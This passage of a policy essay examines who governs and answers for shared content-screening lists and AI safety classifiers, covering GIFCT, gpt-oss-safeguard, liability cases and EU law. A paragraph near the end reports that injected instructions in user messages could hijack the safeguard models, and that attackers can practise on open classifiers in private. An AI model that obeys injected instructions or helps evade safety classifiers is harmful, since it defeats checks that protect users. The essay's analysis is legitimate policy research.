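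The government still wanted terrorist material blocked after the IWF refused to cover it. From 2008, the authorities gave filtering companies their own secret list, which held about 1,000 addresses by 2013. They did not notify the affected websites or let them appeal. The companies first used the list in places such as schools and libraries, and in 2014 the main internet providers agreed to add it to their family filters. The list was much harder to justify than the Newzbin2 order, because the government chose the targets in secret and nobody could challenge its decisions.

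### Changing an AI classifier by editing its instructions

A provider of AI screening can now add a category without collecting training examples. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free classifiers that take a written policy as input along with the item to be checked. If someone edits the policy, the classifier applies the new wording to the next request. An older classifier with fixed categories would usually need retraining on new examples.

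Suppose a provider screens ten million prompts a day under a policy that prohibits "instructions for making weapons". After an attack creates demand for broader screening, an employee changes this to the vaguer "instructions for making or using dangerous objects". If the new wording catches another 0.05% of prompts, the provider will block 5,000 more every day, including questions about kitchen knives and chainsaws.

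The restraints on the IWF's list are mostly missing here. The law does not define "unsafe" or "dangerous" topics, the change takes almost no effort, and no analyst has to examine each new item. Reputation can restrain a provider only if its customers notice the change. OpenAI has acknowledged that classifiers trained on many thousands of examples can outperform its policy-reading models, so a quickly added category may also produce more errors.

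Who writes the policy affects how many applications a change reaches. A deployer that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines can change the rules only for its own application, but a hosted provider that edits a policy can change them for every customer at once.

A deployer's code can also start enforcing new categories automatically. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score for each category and a single overall flag for the item. When OpenAI introduced its current model in September 2024, it added two categories for advice on illegal acts. Any deployer that switched to this model and blocked every flagged item began enforcing the new categories too. A deployer that checked each category separately could leave the new ones out.

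### Categories that AI providers added in 2025 and 2026

Providers have announced several extensions since the start of 2025.

| Date | Addition | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic announced a classifier for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, which it uses on conversations with Claude | Anthropic, working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration |
| August 2025 | Cloudflare added unsafe topics, such as violence and self-harm, to a tool that had looked for personal data in prompts | Cloudflare, using the categories in Meta's Llama Guard |
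| November 2025 | Amazon extended Bedrock Guardrails to harmful content inside computer code, such as comments and variable names | Amazon |
| March 2026 | OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, to use with gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, with advice from outside child-safety groups |
| 2026 | OpenAI released its CSAM image classifier | OpenAI, with help from NCMEC |

OpenAI's CSAM classifier is the easiest of these to defend. It deals with a serious crime, and the law defines the material fairly clearly. The classifier makes mistakes, but the category it screens for is narrow.

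Anthropic's nuclear classifier also addresses a grave and fairly specific danger, and the government agency brought expertise that the company lacked. But the classifier still had trouble with context, and it flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put the subject in the news. Anthropic identified these false alarms with a further check. Users and deployers had no formal say in the decision to add the classifier.

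OpenAI's teenage policies are broader, including restrictions on harmful body ideals and romantic role play. These restrictions make sense in an application for 14-year-olds, but would block much legitimate fiction and conversation in an application for adults. OpenAI lets each deployer decide whether to use the policies and edit them as needed. A hosted service that turned them on for all its customers would be much harder to defend.

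Cloudflare's addition was also optional, since customers choose which topics to block. Its categories came from Llama Guard, whose list draws on a set of hazards from MLCommons, an industry nonprofit, and includes broad subjects such as specialised medical, legal or financial advice. A website that blocks every topic on the list may therefore reject an ordinary question about medicine under a category that neither the website nor Cloudflare wrote.

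Amazon's change kept the existing categories but applied them to a new kind of content. This closes a loophole, because someone could otherwise hide abusive text in a program's comments. It could also wrongly block the code for content filters, which has to include examples of abusive words.

Older shared lists may also reach AI applications. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names Anthropic among seven new members that year. Membership makes a company eligible to use the hash database, though GIFCT's announcement does not mention whether Anthropic uses it. Companies built the database mainly to find material that people post for others to see. Someone who uploads propaganda to a chatbot may want it translated for a news report, so a match there would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

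## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose a journalist uploads an extremist group's video to an AI translation tool to report on it. The video matches an entry on a shared list, and the tool closes her account. Within a week, a transcription service and a video editor that use the same list close her accounts too. She wants an explanation, all three accounts back, and somebody to pay for the work she lost.

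Each organisation made only part of the decision, so each can send her to another.

| Organisation | What it decided | Why it may send her elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | To close her account | It did not put the video on the list |
| Screening provider | That her upload matched | It has no contract with her and closed nothing |
| Body that set the category | What counts as terrorist material | It never saw the video or her account |

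All of these replies may be true. If the list is GIFCT's, another company added the hash, and she cannot find out which one.

Who should correct the mistake depends on what went wrong. If the video is ordinary news footage, the entry is wrong and the company that added it should remove it. If the video is propaganda, the entry is right, and the mistake was to close a journalist's account for translating it. Deleting the hash would damage the list, so each deployer has to reconsider its own decision. The journalist cannot tell which mistake was made unless a deployer looks at her upload and explains what happened.

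Her complaint may also never reach the provider. The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) gives the example of My AI, a Snapchat chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In the app, users could report a bad answer only to Snapchat. OpenAI had a feedback form on its website, but users had to find it, and OpenAI did not require deployers to forward complaints.

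### Douek's argument about content cartels

Social media companies faced this problem before AI applications did. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or users without adequate oversight. It argues that such a group can be as troubling as an unaccountable monopoly. Users gain little from a choice of platforms if every platform enforces the same secret list.

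In her view, joint decisions are harder to challenge than a single company's, because outsiders cannot see who made them. Joint decisions also look more legitimate than they may be. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes to the database, but nobody outside could check whether any of these came from legitimate news reports. Large companies also gain power over small ones, which rarely have the staff to check entries.

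The public may also mistake joint action for independent agreement. In 2019, Facebook, Google and Twitter each removed accounts they linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. The companies had shared information, and Google described its removals as consistent with what the other two had announced. Twitter soon turned out to have removed some innocent accounts.

Douek wants platforms to keep cooperating in some cases. Islamic State's supporters made heavy use of JustPaste.it, a content-sharing site run by one Polish man. He struggled to moderate Arabic content and might have had to remove all of it, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. Douek supports cooperation on material that is illegal and fairly easy to define, if small companies cannot build the tools themselves. CSAM meets that test. She thinks each company should set and defend its own rule on "glorification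 of terrorism", yet glorification accounts for about three-quarters of the behaviour labels in GIFCT's database.

Where companies do cooperate, she proposes independent overseers who can demand information, figures that outsiders can audit, and a fairer division of power between large and small members. She also wants appeals to reach the shared database: "If there is centralized censorship, there should be centralized remediation." A user who won an appeal on one platform would then not have to appeal again on the others.

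A central appeals body would help the journalist most if the hash is wrong. If the hash is right, the three companies may still have different rules about propaganda in journalism, which a central ruling could not easily replace. The body would also need to see the disputed video, which GIFCT doesn't hold. Douek calls her proposals general and doesn't specify who would pay for such a body.

### What GIFCT's governing bodies can compel

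When Douek wrote, GIFCT's founders had promised to make it independent but had published no details. It is now a separate nonprofit and has created versions of several institutions she asked for. Companies still hold all the votes. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, three founding companies (Meta, Microsoft and YouTube) sit on the operating board. The wider membership elects up to two more companies each year, and chose Discord and Twitch for 2026.

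GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee represents people outside the industry. Most of its members come from civil society, and it also includes six governments, the European Union and a United Nations counter-terrorism body. *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), GIFCT's call for applicants, describes the committee as a strategic adviser to the board.

GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026) gives the committee some independence. The committee elects its chair, who cannot represent a member company or a government. The board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations and give it summaries of board minutes. But the board may reject every recommendation, and the committee's chair attends board meetings without a vote. GIFCT's staff have to answer the committee's requests for information only "to the extent it is possible". GIFCT also pays the chair and employs the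 committee's support staff.

These terms do not let the committee hear the journalist's case, order a company to remove a hash, or reopen an account. It can criticise GIFCT in its annual report, which GIFCT publishes, so the board's reputation may suffer if it ignores the committee. In a letter to the founding companies that appears on the website of APC, a network of digital rights groups, civil society groups had warned that transparency towards the committee alone would not be enough.

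GIFCT has more leverage over companies that want to join. They must be able to handle users' appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to respecting human rights. GIFCT reported that in 2024, four platforms working towards membership published their first transparency report and four made the human rights commitment. These are useful changes, but the published membership conditions don't require a company to tell the journalist that a shared hash led to the block, or to pass a successful appeal on to the company that added the hash.

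GIFCT also reports on itself every year and published its seventh report in May 2026. A person cannot use totals for a whole database to find out what happened to her upload.

### Due diligence and government involvement

Participants in the Global Network Initiative's October 2025 discussion wanted companies and database operators to assess human rights risks continuously rather than occasionally. They suggested human review of high-risk signals, limits on bulk downloads and automatic alerts about unusual activity. Like Douek, they wanted users to be able to challenge wrong decisions and the database to be corrected as a result. One participant argued that abandoning shared systems would probably create greater human rights risks than using them, especially for children.

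The Global Network Initiative cannot impose any of this on a screening provider, and its history shows how much an outside check can miss. Google and Yahoo helped found it in 2008 after scandals over their conduct in China, and it arranged human rights audits of its members. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed American surveillance on a scale that the audits had not uncovered. Douek reports that EFF, a founding member, resigned as a result.

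Government involvement makes it harder to determine who is responsible. The Global Network Initiative cites Ireland's central bank, which is a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act. When the bank reports a suspected scam, platforms must give the report priority. This is risky if the flagger checks its reports poorly, the categories are vague or oversight is weak.

The Act requires trusted flaggers to publish yearly reports on their notices, and a regulator can withdraw their status if too many notices are inaccurate. No such regulator holds a company to account for adding bad hashes to a private database.

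### Immunity for filtering tools in the United States

None of these bodies can make anyone pay the journalist, so she might go to court. If she sued the screening provider in the United States, it would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of which protects companies that give others the technical means to restrict access to material they consider objectionable.

In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that the law can protect makers of filters because it expressly includes software that can "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content". The court rejected the adware company Zango's argument that Congress had meant to protect only websites and internet providers. The law also requires a protected service to give multiple users access to a computer server. Kaspersky met this condition because its customers' software fetched updates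 from its servers. A hosted AI classifier should meet it easily, but a classifier that a deployer downloads and runs alone is a harder case.

The court also reasoned that an unhappy Kaspersky customer could uninstall the product and buy a less restrictive one. That reasoning applies poorly to AI screening, because the deployer chooses the screen and the journalist can't uninstall it.

In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit excluded anticompetitive blocking from this protection. According to the court's account, quoted in Tushnet's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), neither company had flagged the other's products for eight years. Malwarebytes then began to classify as unwanted any program that, by its own account, users did not seem to like. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal in 2020, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives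 Cybersecurity Company's Claims Against Competitor*.

A trial judge then dismissed the case on other grounds, treating the labels "malicious" and "threat" as opinions. In June 2023, the appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the labels were statements of fact, as Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023) explains. Enigma could therefore try to prove them false. A year later, according to Tushnet's *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024), the trial judge let Enigma's claims for false advertising and interference with its business continue, although Malwarebytes had argued that its labels were not advertising.

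Goldman's *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* criticises the whole series of rulings. He finds the link to advertising strained. That link depends on the idea that a free trial sells more subscriptions if it reports more threats, including a competitor's products.

Under these rulings, an AI screening provider that also sells AI applications may have to defend itself in court if it labels a rival's chatbot "malicious". The rulings are little help to the journalist, because false advertising law protects commercial interests and she doesn't compete with anyone involved. In 2020, a federal judge held that Malwarebytes was immune when another software maker, Asurvio, sued over similar labels, because the two companies were not competitors.

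Parents whom a company wrongly reports for CSAM face a further obstacle because federal law shields companies from most claims over their reports to NCMEC, unless the company acted intentionally, maliciously or recklessly.

### Contract limits and Delta's lawsuit

A deployer's contract with its provider usually limits what the deployer can recover. A common clause caps damages at the fees the deployer paid over the past year. Suppose a deployer pays $6,000 a year, and a faulty update to the screening service leads it to wrongly close 2,000 accounts. If it pays each affected user $50, it spends $100,000 and can recover at most $6,000. If the screening is free, the same clause may leave it with nothing.

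Delta Air Lines is testing such limits in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 and says it lost about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers say the contract caps damages at a few million dollars. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). This matters because courts often refuse to enforce a cap when the supplier was grossly negligent.

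News outlets disagreed about who had won. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed that the judge had narrowed a fraud claim and that Delta had already withdrawn other claims, including one for product liability. But the claims that matter most for damages survived. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, the judge also let Delta argue that CrowdStrike had accessed its computers without permission. CrowdStrike says the contract allowed it to update them.

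The ruling sent the case towards trial without deciding whether CrowdStrike owes anything. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's accounts from after August 2025, still lists the suit.

Delta's passengers are in much the same position as users of an AI application, because they had no contract with the supplier. In June 2025, CrowdStrike announced that a federal court had dismissed a class action that air passengers had brought against it. The court held that federal airline law bars state-law claims about airline services, even against a supplier. Delta still faces claims from its passengers, some of which a federal judge revived in January, according to Caulder (2026) in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*.

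A deployer could likewise have to pay its users while it tries to recover the money from its supplier, although airline law does not apply to chatbots. Insurance may not cover the loss quickly. According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, United Airlines' insurer refused to pay for losses from the same outage, arguing that others had already compensated the airline in full.

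### When joint blocking raises antitrust questions

James Grimmelmann, who reviewed Douek's essay for Jotwell, observed that the term "content cartels" points to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors even when the competitors cite safety. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that a trade association had unfairly denied its gas burner a seal of approval, that rivals had influenced the tests, and that gas companies would not supply gas to burners without the seal. The US Supreme Court let the case proceed.

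A deployer that independently chooses a popular classifier, or a GIFCT member that finds a match and applies its own rules, has not agreed to anything with its competitors. The legal risk rises if competitors agree to block everything that a shared service flags, or if one of them uses a shared list against a rival. The adult performers who sued Meta alleged such conduct but could not prove it.

The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar distinction in 2025, when it let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic. Omnicom had to promise not to join agreements to withhold advertising from publishers because of their politics, but individual advertisers could still choose where their own advertisements appeared.

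These rules give the people who run shared databases a reason to leave every final decision to their members. Doing so protects competition but also makes it easier for GIFCT to send the journalist back to each company. A joint promise to review appeals would carry less antitrust risk than a joint promise to block, because it would not force any company to turn a user away. Douek notes that a Stanford report proposed a legal exemption for companies that cooperate against disinformation but also called for outside oversight.

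### Reasons and appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

*The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) contrasts two ways to review moderation decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, a private body, selects important cases about Meta's own services, while the Digital Services Act, a public law, requires platforms in the EU to set up internal complaint systems.

Under the Act, a hosting service that removes a user's material or closes an account for breaking its rules must tell the user the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. It doesn't have to name the company that supplied those tools.

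Online platforms, which show users' material to the public, have further duties. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and must not let software alone decide them. Users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, although the platform need not follow its decision. Firms with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in yearly turnover are generally exempt from these further duties.

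| Service | Must give reasons | Must offer an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Large site where users publish AI images | Yes | Yes |
| Small site of the same kind | Yes | No |
| Private photo editor that stores users' pictures | Probably | No |
| Chatbot with private conversations | Disputed | No |
| Screening provider that only returns verdicts | Probably not | No |

The Act probably does not cover the screening provider, because it applies to services that transmit or store information for their users, and a classifier only assesses information for a deployer. The journalist would therefore have to pursue each deployer separately. If her translation tool keeps everything private, she may get reasons but no right to appeal.

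An outside appeal can be worth making where one is available. Between November 2024 and August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions, which covered Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. But that share includes cases that users won because the platform never sent the disputed content, so it does not measure how often platforms are wrong.

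The Act also puts indirect pressure on providers. All but small firms must report on the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated tools they use for moderation, so a deployer that buys its screening will need those figures from its provider.

### Whether the AI Act covers a safety classifier

The EU's AI Act covers a stand-alone safety classifier, but it normally imposes few duties on the company that sells it. The Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that infers whether a prompt is unsafe. Software that checks against a hash list probably falls outside the definition, because it only compares strings under fixed rules.

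The Act gives most duties to providers and deployers of high-risk systems. A provider must test and document the system, state its accuracy and supply instructions. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. These rules would help the journalist, but content moderation is not named in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

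A classifier can still come under the stricter rules through the product that contains it. If a company builds a classifier into a high-risk hiring tool, the classifier's supplier must agree in writing to give the company the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt. A classifier that keeps a talking toy from giving children dangerous advice might itself be high-risk, because the Act covers safety components of some regulated products, including certain toys.

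If a classifier built from a large language model can still perform many tasks, its developer may owe documentation to companies that build on it. This documentation would help deployers understand the classifier, but it would not give a blocked user a way to appeal.

### Data protection and compensation in the EU

Data protection law may apply to the provider more directly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on that score when it refuses a loan. By the same reasoning, a provider whose verdicts automatically close accounts might owe the journalist an explanation and a human review.

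She would have to show that losing the account affected her about as seriously as a legal decision. The provider could also argue that it processed her data only on the deployer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA kept its own records on people. If she succeeded, the provider could not refuse to explain simply by calling its methods a trade secret, because the court held in 2025 that a regulator or judge must weigh such secrets against the person's right to know.

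Compensation is harder to get. The Digital Services Act lets users claim for losses caused by a breach of the Act, but a company can follow every required procedure and still reach the wrong decision. New EU product liability rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including defective components. A court would have to decide whether a classifier is defective when it makes a kind of mistake that its maker disclosed. The rules allow claims for destroyed personal data but not for data used for work. A parent who permanently lost family photographs might have a claim against the provider, but the journalist could not claim for her working files.

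## Ways to govern shared screening, compared

Courts may take years to settle who pays for a wrong block, but somebody has to stop wrong blocks as soon as they start. Suppose a screening provider releases a new version of its classifier on a Friday night, and it treats the phrase "shooting pain" as a threat of violence. Forty applications use the classifier, including symptom checkers, a pharmacy's chatbot and a diary for people with chronic illnesses, and their users start getting refusals.

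How long this lasts depends on how the screening is governed. An industry consortium could run it, public authorities could supervise the provider, or independent testers could check its work. Deployers could also run classifiers on their own machines or use several providers at once. Most of these arrangements can be combined, but they differ considerably in speed and cost.

### A consortium with outside advisers

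In a consortium, the companies that use a shared list or classifier also run it. GIFCT already works this way. Companies vote on its board, and outside advisers can recommend changes but not order them. A similar body for AI screening could agree on what counts as a violent threat, let members report mistakes to one another, and let each member decide how to respond to a flag.

An advisory committee of deployers needs no new law, and its members know how their own products go wrong. But blocked users and deployers outside the membership have no vote. A committee that meets a few times a year also cannot respond to urgent faults, so it is most useful for questions that can wait, such as whether a category has become too broad.

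Membership can also be expensive for small companies. The transparency reports and appeals that GIFCT requires could easily cost a five-person company more than the screening does.

### Public supervision of critical suppliers

Like AI applications that share a few classifiers, banks depend on a few cloud companies, and they have done so for longer. In 2021, a Bank of England committee concluded that the banks' dependence could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The EU and the UK now both oversee such suppliers more directly.

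The EU's rules, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), have applied since January 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisors chose the suppliers to oversee:

1. They collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts.
2. They assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it.
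3. They notified the suppliers they considered critical and let them respond before making a final decision.

In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms.

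According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), a lead overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and issue recommendations, and the law allows financial penalties in some circumstances. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) adds that supervisors can examine how a supplier reports incidents, uses subcontractors and protects its systems. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at only about 30, or fewer than two per supplier. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies.

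The list does not yet include any specialist AI developer. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. One official, Marc Andries, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. Suppliers can apply voluntarily, according to PayTechLaw.

In the UK, the Treasury chooses the suppliers, generally on the regulators' advice. Oversight of the first four, all large cloud and technology companies, began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, followed in November, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial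 system.

HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, as saying that the government may one day need to consider including AI firms in the regime. The Treasury still expects to choose only a small number of suppliers.

The registers are the part of DORA most worth copying for AI screening. Nobody can currently say how many applications depend on any one screening provider. If deployers had to record which provider they use and for what, a regulator could find the services whose failure would affect the most people.

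The rest would need more adaptation. Financial supervisors look mainly at resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers from trouble, so they might not count a classifier's prompt but wrong answer about "shooting pain" as an incident. A fault affecting forty health applications would also be unlikely to threaten financial stability, so a regime for screening would need its own criteria, such as how many people a fault could shut out and how quickly deployers could switch services. Financial firms in the EU and the UK remain responsible for managing their suppliers, and deployers would presumably keep the same duty.

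It is too early to tell whether supervision reduces failures. The first annual DORA report traced a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure supports supervising suppliers as well as banks, but it does not measure the effect of that supervision.

### Independent testing and audit

Outside testers can check whether the verdicts are right, which supervisors of resilience do not examine. AMTSO's work on antivirus tests and the audit of NCMEC's hash list are older examples. For AI, Hartmann and colleagues point to AILuminate, a public safety benchmark that MLCommons maintains in numbered versions. Its working group includes companies, academics and civil society groups. AILuminate tests AI models rather than the classifiers that screen them, but a similar body could test classifiers.

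It might keep a secret collection of harmless sentences from medicine, law and other fields, and run each new classifier on them before release. If one harmless medical sentence in 1,000 contains "shooting pain", a random sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance of including the phrase. If one in 10,000 contains it, the chance is 39%. Testing before release therefore finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones.

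Testers also need to know what to demand from a provider. Hartmann and colleagues wrote ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, with research in mind, and consider seven of them suitable for any measurement tool. The other three are contextuality, which they tie to abusive language, and uncertainty and legitimacy, which assume that people disagree about what the tool measures. The list divides differently for live screening.

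| Requirement | What it asks for | Does it carry over to live screening? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind each result, and a fixed version | Yes, so that a deployer can recheck a disputed block |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Yes |
| Contextuality | Scores that consider the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Yes, but at a cost in privacy |
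| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is | For contested categories, where a low-agreement case can go to a reviewer |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for every language | Yes |
| Independence | An open-source tool, free of any vendor and separate from what it evaluates | Partly, because open code and weights also help abusers |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and labelling rules open to outside audit | Partly, because only approved auditors could examine CSAM training data |
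| Legitimacy | A definition agreed with affected communities, with disagreements on record | For contested categories such as hate speech, less so for CSAM |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes | Yes, with much shorter deadlines |
| Sustainability | Funding that no single funder can end by leaving | Yes |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. They also acknowledge that contextuality and transparency would leave a tool's operators holding more personal data. A screening provider could avoid collecting some of that data by asking what an application is for instead of who the user is. For example, knowing that a message came from a symptom checker would be enough to make sense of "shooting pain".

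The list leaves out some requirements for live screening. A researcher can rerun a study after someone repairs the tool, but a blocked user needs help at once. Providers of live screening should therefore also have to meet uptime standards, let deployers override verdicts, and tell deployers about faults.

### Classifiers that deployers run themselves

A deployer that downloads a classifier decides when to replace it. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage of open tools because it protects developers from unexpected updates. The faulty Friday version would reach only the deployers that chose to install it.

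OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gives deployers control over the rules as well. A traditional classifier never sees the rules, only examples that its makers have labelled. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies the rules at the moment of use, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. A check on our example would work like this:

1. The deployer writes a policy: "Flag threats to injure a person. Do not flag descriptions of symptoms."
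2. Its software gives the model this policy together with a user's message, "I get shooting pain in my left leg."
3. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the message, and the deployer can read that reasoning.
4. The model returns a verdict, and the deployer's software decides whether to block the message, let it through or ask a person.

If the verdict is wrong, the deployer can edit the policy and try again within minutes. The reasoning may help explain the mistake, but it can also contain invented material, including rules not in the policy, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

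In one test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%. Scoring this strict can give a fairly accurate model a low score. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right on only 47% of items. On two public datasets, both models scored between 79% and 83% on F1, which combines precision and recall.

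The smaller model fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, so many small companies could run it. But it is slow for a classifier. OpenAI limits the computing power its own similar system needs by using faster classifiers to choose what that system examines. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches.

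A small deployer also needs software for human reviewers, a reasonable starting policy, and examples to test it on. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) works on all three. It is a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, helped produce instructions for developers, and set up a community where users of open safety models can share results.

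When thousands of deployers download the same model, they all get the same blind spots. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has raised a related concern about values. Quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (2025), he warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Uniformity also helps attackers, who can download the model and practise on it in private.

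OpenAI's tests suggest that attackers could sometimes hijack the models by putting instructions in a user message. The larger model resisted about 73% of these attempts and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI ran these tests with the models acting as chatbots, so the rates for classification may differ.

Supporters of open tools reply that openness lets more people find and repair the weaknesses. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that publishing a defence may cause problems in the short term but makes it harder to get around in the long run. He added that small companies probably could not train such a model themselves. Deployers can also write different policies, so two applications that use the same model may block different things.

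The reply is convincing about repairs, because a deployer may be able to fix the "shooting pain" error by adding one sentence to its policy, without waiting for anyone. It is less convincing about variety. A company too small to train a classifier may also lack the time to write a careful policy. If most deployers copy the same template, they will share many errors, and each will have to find and fix them separately.

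### Several providers and how to count their votes

In November 2026, the European Central Bank advised financial firms to plan fallbacks across several AI and cloud suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A deployer can also send every request to several classifiers instead of keeping a second provider in reserve, but then it needs a rule for combining their results.

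Suppose a deployer uses three classifiers, each of which misses 10% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. In one day it receives 1,000 prohibited requests and a million permitted ones. The table shows the expected errors when the classifiers make mistakes independently and when all three make half of their mistakes on the same requests.

| Rule | Misses (independent) | Wrong blocks (independent) | Misses (half shared) | Wrong blocks (half shared) |
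|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one classifier | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Block if any one flags | 1 | 29,701 | 50 | 19,925 |
| Block if at least two flag | 28 | 298 | 58 | 5,075 |
| Block only if all three flag | 271 | 1 | 192 | 5,000 |

When a single flag is enough to block a request, a prohibited request gets through only if all three classifiers miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But a permitted request has to pass all three checks, so wrong blocks nearly triple. Requiring all three flags before blocking almost eliminates wrong blocks but nearly triples misses.

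Shared errors weaken both effects. Blocking on any flag still leaves 50 misses, because no rule can catch a request that all three classifiers miss. It also doubles wrong blocks instead of tripling them. If the classifiers shared all their errors, every row would be the same, and the deployer would pay for three classifiers but get the results of one.

In this example, the majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single classifier, even when half the errors are shared. Other rules suit particular content. For suspected CSAM, a deployer might act on a flag from any one classifier, provided a trained person reviews it before anyone loses an account. For rude comments, it might act only when all three classifiers agree.

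OpenAI requires agreement between two stages in some of its own screening. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, fast classifiers first select content that may be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. Anything the first stage misses never reaches the second, so OpenAI sets the fast classifiers to catch as much as possible.

A single provider could also combine the three classifiers and sell the result as one service. In their work on hiring, Hedden and Raghavan point out that a combined system can always match a diverse set of algorithms, because it can simulate them and copy the outcome. But they doubt that combining algorithms is always practical, since someone may have to repeat each developer's work.

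In screening, the combined system also changes whom the errors affect. Suppose the million permitted requests come from different people, each of whom tries all 40 applications. If every application picks one of the three independent classifiers, and each classifier is used by at least one application, 29,701 people are wrongly blocked by at least one application, but only one person is blocked by all 40. If all 40 use a combined service with majority voting, only 298 people are wrongly blocked, but every application blocks them. The combined service is much better overall, as long as those 298 people can get a quick review.

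A small deployer that uses several providers pays extra fees and sends users' content to more companies. Someone also has to make the services work together. François and colleagues report that open safety tools often duplicate one another and don't interoperate, which adds to development time.

### The Friday night test

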